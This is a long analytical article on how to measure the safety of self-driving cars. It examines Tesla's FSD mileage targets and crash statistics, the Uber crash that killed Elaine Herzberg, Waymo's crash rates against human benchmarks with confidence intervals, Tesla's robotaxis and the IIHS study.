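Musk has named two mileage targets. In a plan for Tesla published in July 2016, he expected worldwide regulatory approval to take around 6 billion miles, when the fleet was gathering just over 3 million a day. TeslaMagz notes that he kept to the 6 billion figure for years. In January 2026, he wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". Tesla's fleet had driven a little over 7 billion miles by then. Musk was replying to a discussion of Nvidia, which had just announced its own driving software, and CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) suggests that he meant to show how far behind Nvidia was.

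The two targets refer to different things. Six billion miles was Musk's guess at how much evidence regulators would want, and 10 billion was his guess at how much driving experience the software needs. He published no calculation for either. Electrek calls the second number a moved goalpost, since Tesla had just missed its promise of unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. The 10 billion is close to Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion only by coincidence, because theirs is the distance needed to measure the reliability of a finished car.

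Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in May, but the company still didn't offer unsupervised driving to owners. In October, it promised to offer it the following year, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. After 17 billion miles, the software still needed a supervisor, except in a small driverless taxi service.

### Tesla's safety report

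Tesla uses its supervised miles to make safety claims. By May 2026 its website reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which would make FSD eight times safer. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or a similar single-use restraint fires, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact.

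For the US average, Tesla divides all miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow even though no airbag went off, so the US average includes milder crashes than the FSD figure. Tesla argues that this database comes closest to the severity of the crashes in its own data, because most crashes in the main alternative involve only property damage. But Reuters pointed out that the towing database also records which crashes set off airbags. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, an earlier Tesla claim of "10 times safer" fell to about three times. The same correction would reduce today's claim of eight times to a little under three.

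Some of the remaining difference comes from the age of the cars. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and US vehicles 12.8, and most manufacturers have added automatic emergency braking and similar features in the years between. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) lists many further problems. The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that would have reported them to Tesla, and Tesla's report has no figures for deaths. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal rules require companies to report crashes if it was on within 30 seconds. Tesla's count therefore leaves out any crash in which the software created the danger and the driver switched it off six seconds before impact. Tesla says that five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take control.

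FSD's overall collision rate also looks better because it drives mostly on highways, where collisions are rarer. In Tesla's November 2025 report, the average American had one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles on other roads. FSD drove 64% of its miles on highways. At those rates, an average driver with the same mix would go 878,000 miles between collisions, but with only 35% highway miles, they would go 658,000. Tesla publishes separate results for the two kinds of road, which removes much of this effect. But it has to estimate the US average for each by assuming that crashes split between highways and other roads in the same proportions as for manually driven Teslas.

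Tesla's best reply to critics is to compare FSD with its own manually driven cars, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison because all the data come from the same fleet and the same sensors. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reproduced figures in which manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one major collision per 2.2 million miles. FSD had one per 5.3 million miles, which is an improvement of 2.4 times instead of eight. Koopman got 1.8 times for highways alone from the earlier report.

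The fullest version of this comparison is Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of studies that supports the company's request for European exemptions. Major collisions in North America were less frequent with FSD on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 40% on local streets. The comparison covers more than 700 million miles off the highway, and it avoids both the mismatch in crash types and most of the difference between the cars.

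They still don't show that FSD caused the improvement, because owners choose when to switch it on. Suppose that a tenth of all miles carry half of the crash risk, that owners always drive those miles themselves, and that they use FSD for half of the rest. Even if FSD and the owners drove equally well, the owners' crash rate would be 2.45 times FSD's, a gap as large as the one in Tesla's figures. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether owners are this selective, but Reuters cites research showing that drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and tells readers to treat the results as associations rather than causal estimates.

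The same document describes 793,000 miles of engineering tests in Europe with no collisions due to FSD's performance. By the clean-record formula, that distance rules out only rates above one collision per 264,000 miles at 95% confidence, and an engineer supervised throughout.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all federal crash reports on driver-assistance systems, nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert says the high count may simply reflect how far Teslas drive with the software on. Lambert also found that Tesla blacks out the description of what happened in 99.9% of these crashes. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla says the descriptions are confidential business information. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators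 asked NHTSA why it allows the redactions and whether it has ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims. Tesla didn't answer detailed questions from Reuters.

Critics also overreach, since rising crash counts don't establish that Tesla's software got worse. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a financial newsletter, found that reported airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose 160% on highways and 186% on other roads between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, and argues that crashes are growing faster than miles. But the federal reports behind those counts also cover Autopilot, Tesla's older system, and FSD's lifetime mileage grew quickly too, from 6.4 billion miles in November 2025 to about 17 billion in November 2026.

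Tesla has also used its figures to seek approval abroad. Its policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. The estimate is based on replacing every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles, with an FSD-equipped Tesla, and equals 87% of US road deaths in 2025. The Swedish Transport Agency replied that it would "look behind headline figures".

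### What a supervisor hides

Even a perfect comparison between FSD and manual driving would measure how safe the car is with a person supervising it. If the software alone would cause a major collision every 100,000 miles, and owners caught 98% of its mistakes, there would be a collision every 5 million miles, close to what Tesla reports. Software that would cause one every million miles, with owners who caught 80% of its mistakes, would have the same record. The first system would be ten times as dangerous as the second without supervision, but a tester who counted only crashes could not detect the difference over any number of supervised miles.

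Tesla similarly argues in its own defence that judging FSD only by how it carries out manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization", because the system's safety also depends on driver monitoring, warnings and the driver's ability to take over. This is a fair argument for approving a supervised product, but it means Tesla can't use that product's record as evidence for removing the driver.

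The supervisor can also make the record worse by causing crashes. A driver may take over needlessly and swerve, misunderstand whether the system is on, or stop paying attention because they aren't driving. Some of these crashes wouldn't happen if nobody were in the seat, so a supervised record isn't even a reliable lower limit on how often the car would crash alone.

Drivers tend to pay less attention as the software improves. Someone who hasn't had to intervene for a month has less reason to expect trouble than someone who intervenes every few miles. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, citing studies in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. In the example above, the software made a tenth as many mistakes, but owners caught 80% of them instead of 98%, so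 the crash rate didn't change. If they had caught only 70%, the better software would have led to more crashes, one every 3.3 million miles.

Tesla says its drivers remain attentive. It found that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes made with FSD on came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, and that drivers using FSD showed 67% fewer signs of fatigue than those driving manually. These results are somewhat reassuring, but 2.5% is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and a camera can detect whether a driver's eyes are on the road but not whether the driver is ready to brake. Former employees told Reuters about clips in which owners took over at the last second because FSD hadn't recognised a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would soon allow people to text and drive, "essentially", but it had not done so six months later.

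### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Paying and training supervisors doesn't ensure that they stay attentive. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving test car.

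The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, which was enough time to stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid hard braking at false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

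Uber relied on the safety driver to cover these gaps. The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, with a television programme streaming on a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, which it considered a predictable effect of automation. Uber seldom reviewed the recordings from its driver-facing cameras, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person accounts for $1.60 a mile in the cost estimate above. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that drug impairment had probably contributed to Herzberg's decision to cross.

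### Who bears the risk

Herzberg had no part in Uber's test and nothing to gain from it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. When customers do the testing, much of the responsibility moves to the owner. Tesla tells owners that they must supervise the car, and has often cited those warnings when people sue it after serious crashes, according to Reuters. The defence doesn't always work. Tesla has appealed a $243 million verdict it faced in 2025 over a Florida crash in which a car using Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman.

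A test's expected harm is easy to estimate if we assume how dangerous the car is. When test miles replace ordinary driving, as they do on an FSD owner's commute, the extra deaths equal the distance times the human death rate times k − 1, where k is the car's death rate divided by the human rate. The figures below use the 2025 human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Test distance | Deaths at the human rate | Extra deaths if the car is twice as deadly | Extra deaths if it is four times as deadly |
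|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 275 million miles | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| 11 billion miles | 121 | 121 | 363 |

A factor of four is realistic to consider because Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers by the company's own benchmark (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). That comparison covers crashes of all kinds and does not directly measure deaths.

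A dedicated test fleet does more harm than the table suggests, because nobody would otherwise have driven its miles. Even a fleet as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million additional miles, and one four times as deadly would cause 12. Only some of a taxi service's miles are additional, since its passengers would have made many of the trips in another car, but its cars also drive empty between rides.

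Few developers would let a fleet that bad finish the test. At four times the human death rate, the first death would come after 23 million miles on average, and stopping there would limit the deaths to that one crash. If the injury rate were also four times the national average, the cars would have injured about 70 people by then, compared with 17 or 18 for human drivers over the same distance. A developer who monitors injuries and is willing to act on them could therefore stop the test long before the first death.

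## What have driverless cars shown on the road so far?

Waymo has driven far enough with nobody at the wheel to show that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, and in far fewer serious ones. It hasn't shown that they are in fewer fatal crashes. No other operator has published enough for outsiders to draw either conclusion.

### What Waymo could test as its miles grew

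A driverless fleet would have to drive 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it has fewer of them per mile than Waymo's human benchmark. The distance is 1.9 million miles for airbag crashes and 14 million for crashes with a serious injury or worse. For deaths, measured against the national rate for 2025, it is 272 million miles.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 7.1 million miles by the autumn of 2023. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) found that over that distance the cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, and significantly fewer crashes reported to the police, than human drivers. The distance was too short to show whether they also had fewer crashes with serious injuries. At today's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.5 such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet only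 as safe as human drivers would have had a 23% chance of having none.

By the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare three types of crash statistically with human benchmarks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury or worse. At today's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 12 crashes of the last type over that distance, so a fleet with six or fewer would have had a significantly lower rate.

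Since then, extra miles have made the estimates more precise without changing them much. In June 2025, at 96 million miles, Waymo had 79% fewer airbag crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. The table gives the three most recent results, from Waymo's data page at the end of 2025, a Waymo (2026) blog post in June and the current data page. Numbers in brackets are crashes avoided.

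| Period ending | Driverless miles | Serious injury or worse | Airbag deployment | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 million | 92% fewer (35) | 83% fewer (230) | 82% fewer (544) |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer (47) | 82% fewer (305) | 82% fewer (707) |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer (55) | 82% fewer (357) | 82% fewer (841) |

### Three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58

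Waymo doesn't show its total crash counts next to these percentages, but they can be calculated. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 94.82%, human drivers would have had 55 / 0.9482, or about 58, and Waymo had 3. The same calculation gives the counts for the other two rows.

| Severity level | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
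|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |

A count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6, so the 95% needs a margin of error. The exact Poisson interval has as its upper end the average m at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

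This gives m = 8.77. The lower end is 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Luck does not plausibly explain this gap, because a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have three or fewer serious crashes less than once in a billion billion attempts.

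The count of serious crashes is less certain than the arithmetic. Waymo's figures imply that the count was already 3 in December 2025 and didn't rise over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 more serious crashes. This may be partly because Waymo relies on police reports to classify a crash as serious, and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get a report before publication.

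Waymo's figures seem to omit a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to Waymo's federal report as reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's percentages for the Phoenix area, which includes Scottsdale, imply only one serious crash there in the whole period, presumably a fatal one in 2025. The police may have rated the SUV driver's injuries as less than incapacitating, or Waymo may not have had the report yet.

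Missing reports could change the size of the reduction but could not turn it into an increase. Waymo's record would remain significantly better than the benchmark unless the company had missed about 40 serious crashes.

The second half of 2026 may look somewhat worse. Waymo has reported at least three more crashes with alleged serious injuries since June, and in each, another vehicle came into the Waymo's path from the wrong side of the road. In July, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and struck a Waymo with two riders inside (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In September, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes of traffic and hit a Waymo head-on (The Machine Record). In October, a speeding car in Atlanta bounced off an SUV and a wall into a Waymo that had stopped for it (The Machine Record). Human drivers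 would have had about 15 serious crashes over the distance Waymo probably drove in those four months. If police reports confirm all three injuries and the one in Scottsdale, the overall reduction falls from 95% to about 90%.

### Results in single cities

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the strength of the evidence differs by city. Human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes over the 67 million miles Waymo drove in Los Angeles, so having none is very strong evidence that Waymo is safer. In Austin they would have had 3.6, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 3% chance of having none. In Atlanta they would have had 1.9, and that chance rises to 15%, so the clean record doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer there. Waymo announced statistically significant results in Atlanta in June, but those were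 for airbag crashes and injury crashes.

The percentage reduction in injury crashes also depends on the human drivers used for comparison. Waymo's injury crash rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and only 71% fewer in Phoenix, even though its rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56).

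### Which crashes Waymo avoids

The largest part of the improvement comes from junctions. The table sorts injury crashes by type, for all five areas together.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
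| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo avoided. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half and now make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of human drivers'.

The likely reason is that a car can avoid hitting the one ahead but can do much less about the one behind. Waymo's benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, so a rear-end collision between two human drivers counts twice, once for the car that hit and once for the car in front. A car that never hit anyone, but that other drivers rear-ended as often as they do each other, would have about half the benchmark rate, or 85 crashes instead of 169. Waymo had 88, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the published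 table doesn't separate the cars that hit from the cars that were hit, and a car that brakes more abruptly than people expect could also attract rear-end collisions.

The airbag figures also suggest that Waymo's cars are often hit from behind, since a rear-end collision tends to set off the front airbags of the car that does the hitting. An airbag fired in at least one vehicle in 80 of Waymo's crashes, but in the Waymo itself in only about 13. For human drivers, the car's own airbag fires in about two-thirds of such crashes.

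Crash narratives also support this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the federal reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers often ran into the Waymo. However, Waymo wrote the reports and had little reason to emphasise its own mistakes.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much less clear when another driver crosses the centre line. Its cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

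A low crash rate also doesn't show whether the software handled a particular crash well. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Seven pedestrian injury crashes against an expected 93 is an excellent record, but NHTSA has to decide whether there is a defect, and what the car did near the school matters to that decision.

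### The fatal crashes

At least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo.

The first crash happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo was stopped in traffic with a passenger car behind it. An SUV approached from behind at "an extreme rate of speed", according to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The SUV hit the passenger car and pushed it into the Waymo, which spun and hit another car. The crash killed a person in one of the other vehicles and an animal, and injured five people.

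The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:20 a.m. on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) relays Waymo's account that the car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car hit him and drove off. According to Waymo's report, also on Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo was moving at 8 miles per hour and had no passengers.

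The third fatal crash was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. An SUV struck a man crossing a street at night and threw him about 30 feet. An empty Waymo coming the other way then hit him. He died in hospital. The crash happened after the period Waymo has analysed, and Dallas isn't one of the five areas in its comparison. It is the only one of the three crashes in which the Waymo hit the person who died, so investigators will want to know how much time the car had to react.

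### Why the death rate is still unsettled

Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles by October, exceeding the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's comparisons count every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault. Two people had died in such crashes by June 2026, so Waymo's record no longer meets that condition.

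At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would have had 2.98 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 2, and the exact 95% interval for that count is 0.24 to 7.22, so its death rate could be anywhere from 92% below the human rate to 2.4 times as high. Adding the Dallas death and the miles driven since June doesn't settle the comparison, since Waymo would then have three deaths where human drivers would have had nearly four.

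The national rate is also a crude comparison. It includes fast rural roads, where crashes are deadlier than on city streets, and this makes the human figure too high for Waymo's streets. But it also counts deaths, while Waymo's method counts vehicles in crashes, and this makes the human figure too low. A fatal collision between three human drivers would count three times under Waymo's method. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes, but says it won't use them until it has driven enough for a significant result to be likely.

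If the San Francisco and Tempe deaths are left out because other drivers seem to have caused them, the human rate must also leave out deaths in which the driver being compared didn't cause the crash. Waymo would then have driven 271.3 million miles without a counted death. But if the exclusion removed half of the human total, the distance Waymo would need to drive without such a death would double to about 545 million miles, and it would have covered only about half of that.

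A test with an allowance of two deaths, set in advance, would take 578 million miles, and one with an allowance of three would take 711 million. Waymo now drives about 52 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would reach the first distance in early 2028 and the second later that year, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. Choosing the allowance now, when three deaths are already known, would make an unsafe car more likely to pass.

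Waymo has reduced serious-injury crashes by 95%, but its record so far suggests that deaths have fallen less. The two deaths before July 2026 presumably account for two of its three serious crashes, whereas most serious crashes among human drivers aren't fatal. If deaths had also fallen by 95% from the national rate, Waymo would have expected 0.15 of them, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1%. The comparison is rough and the numbers are tiny. A smaller fall in deaths would make sense if the crashes that remain are mostly ones in which somebody else hits the Waymo, or another car near it, at very high speed. Waymo argues that its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, including speeding, drunkenness and distraction, but that design doesn't stop other drivers from speeding or from driving drunk or distracted.

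### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Six months later, its head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

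Tesla's record of no "notable" crashes in 380,000 miles would not be surprising even for a fleet of average human drivers. If "notable" means a crash that sets off an airbag, Waymo's human benchmark of 1.61 per million miles implies 0.61 crashes over that distance, and the chance of none is e⁻⁰·⁶¹, or 54%. If it means a crash that causes a serious injury or worse, the chance of none is 92%. At 95% confidence, Tesla's record rules out only airbag crash rates above 7.9 per million miles, nearly five times the human benchmark.

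The cars had crashes that Tesla evidently didn't consider notable. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company, counted three driverless crashes a month in the federal reports from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September, a total of 24 in nearly 2 million miles. Tesla's mileage figures suggest that the driverless cars' crashes are growing more slowly than their mileage, although Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster. The fleet had passed 1 million unsupervised miles by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The crash rate was therefore roughly 20 per million miles up to the end of July, 15 in August and 6 in September. The crash counts are small and include very minor contacts that human drivers would never report, so the trend could still reverse.

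Tesla's early injury record may even be good. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash in August or September that put somebody in hospital. If that was the only injury crash in 2 million miles, human drivers would have had six or seven over the same distance, according to Waymo's benchmark for Austin. But Waymo weighted that benchmark towards the streets where its own cars drive, and Tesla's cars may drive on easier ones. Nobody can make a proper comparison until Tesla publishes its mileage by area.

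It is also unclear how much of the driving the software did alone. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the Tesla, three of them since the company began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. Waymo's remote staff give the car information or advice. Motorhead found no crashes in which a remote operator was driving among more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

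Tesla's Cybercab, a new two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). But only four of these happened during driverless taxi service, all at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver.

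Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether that includes supervised miles. Some of the miles probably come from cars with a monitor, although all of them could be driverless. The 1,300 cars now in the fleet would need to average only about 100 miles a day to add 8 million miles in two months, but the fleet was smaller for part of that time. At the human crash rates Waymo uses as benchmarks, 10 million miles of driving would produce about 16 airbag crashes and 38 injury crashes, so that many driverless miles would be enough for a meaningful test of both. Tesla could make that test possible by publishing how many of its miles were driverless.

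### The other operators

Zoox has carried members of the public in Las Vegas since September 2025, in vehicles without a steering wheel. IIHS found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo but had too little mileage data to calculate a rate for Zoox.

Baidu's Apollo Go, in China, is the only service that comes near Waymo in distance driven. Baidu reported more than 140 million driverless kilometres, or 87 million miles, by October 2025. At the rates Waymo uses as benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 18 serious crashes and 140 airbag crashes over that distance, so Apollo Go has driven far enough to compare its rates of both with those of human drivers. But China has no public, crash-by-crash database like NHTSA's, so outsiders can't check how many crashes Apollo Go has had or how bad they were. Nor can they check the crashes of its smaller Chinese competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide,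 which tend to advertise fleet size and the total distance driven by their software, including supervised testing.

Aurora runs driverless trucks, mostly on Texas highways, and had covered just over 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025, five months after it started. Waymo's benchmarks describe passenger cars on city streets, so they don't apply to Aurora. Highway crashes are rarer per mile, but a loaded truck does far more damage, so Aurora will need a benchmark for trucks on the same highways. It will also need many more miles for a useful comparison, because 100,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above 30 crashes per million miles.

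## Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

Waymo can log every mile its cars drive, but nobody keeps such a log for human drivers. Researchers have to estimate the human crash rate from police reports and traffic counts, and their choices of method can triple the estimate. The comparison is still good enough to show that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but it's less reliable for measuring the size of the difference.

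### From police reports to a human benchmark

Waymo's researchers describe their method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). They divide the number of crashes that police recorded in a county over a year by official estimates of the miles people drove there. For San Francisco in 2022, that gives 2.59 crashes per million miles. They then adjust the figure to match the driving Waymo's cars do. The last step in the table comes from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024).

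| San Francisco, police-reported crashes | Human rate per million miles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, all vehicles and roads | 2.59 | |
| Crashed vehicles instead of crashes | 4.24 | +63% |
| Passenger vehicles only | 4.39 | +4% |
| Freeways excluded | 5.86 | +33% |
| Reweighted by where Waymo drives | 8.08 | +38% |

Waymo illustrates the first adjustment, counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes, with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, although each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with a human-driven car has the same record as each of those drivers, but looks twice as dangerous against a benchmark of 0.5. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.78 vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier publications that mistakenly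 compared crashes with crashed vehicles.

Excluding freeways raises the benchmark because people crash less often per mile on them. That's the right choice for a fleet that drives only on ordinary streets, but Waymo has begun to use freeways too, and those miles need their own benchmark. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) puts the human rate of injury crashes on Phoenix freeways at 0.7 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for other Phoenix roads is 1.95. If Waymo applied the 1.95 benchmark to freeway miles, an average human driver would appear to have 64% fewer injury crashes than average.

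The last adjustment accounts for how often Waymo drives in the more dangerous parts of a city. Chen and colleagues divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to Waymo's mileage there:

benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / Σ (Waymo miles in cell)

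Suppose that human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average is 6. A fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of 8.

This adjustment doesn't always help Waymo. Its first San Francisco miles were mostly in the quiet Sunset district, and reweighting lowered the benchmark at that stage. By June 2024, reweighting raised the San Francisco benchmark for serious-injury crashes by 47% but barely changed the Los Angeles one.

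The police count of injury crashes needs a further correction because people don't report all of them. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without that correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate that relies partly on an old telephone survey, so it could be wrong for any particular city.

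Waymo does not make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, although some of those also go unreported. San Francisco's health department found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries. Correcting for this would probably make Waymo look better, but perhaps not by much, because Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which of its own crashes were serious.

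The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when most kinds of crash are more common, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Chen and colleagues calculated that adjusting for this would raise the human crash rates by 5% to 16%, except the rate for fatal crashes, which would fall by 2%. The lack of an adjustment for weather favors Waymo, because it suspends service in the heaviest rain and fog while some people keep driving, but Chen and colleagues say such conditions are rare in Waymo's cities.

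Waymo is right to adjust the human rate, because Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles covers all US roads, including freeways, and leaves out unreported injuries. But nearly all of Waymo's main adjustments raise the human rate. Without them, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is only 13% lower than the national figure, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

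Academics, developers and insurers have agreed on a checklist of precautions for such studies, called Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). Researchers who follow it use the same units and severity thresholds for autonomous vehicles and human drivers, match the driving conditions, and make their work reproducible. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data behind its results, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with other choices.

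### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, is the best outside check. The IIHS researchers removed minor crashes from the data for automated vehicles, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the data for human drivers.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents because companies had reported many incidents more than once. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that had incomplete descriptions. That left 736. They then judged whether each would have been police-reportable if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They classed 80 as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736.

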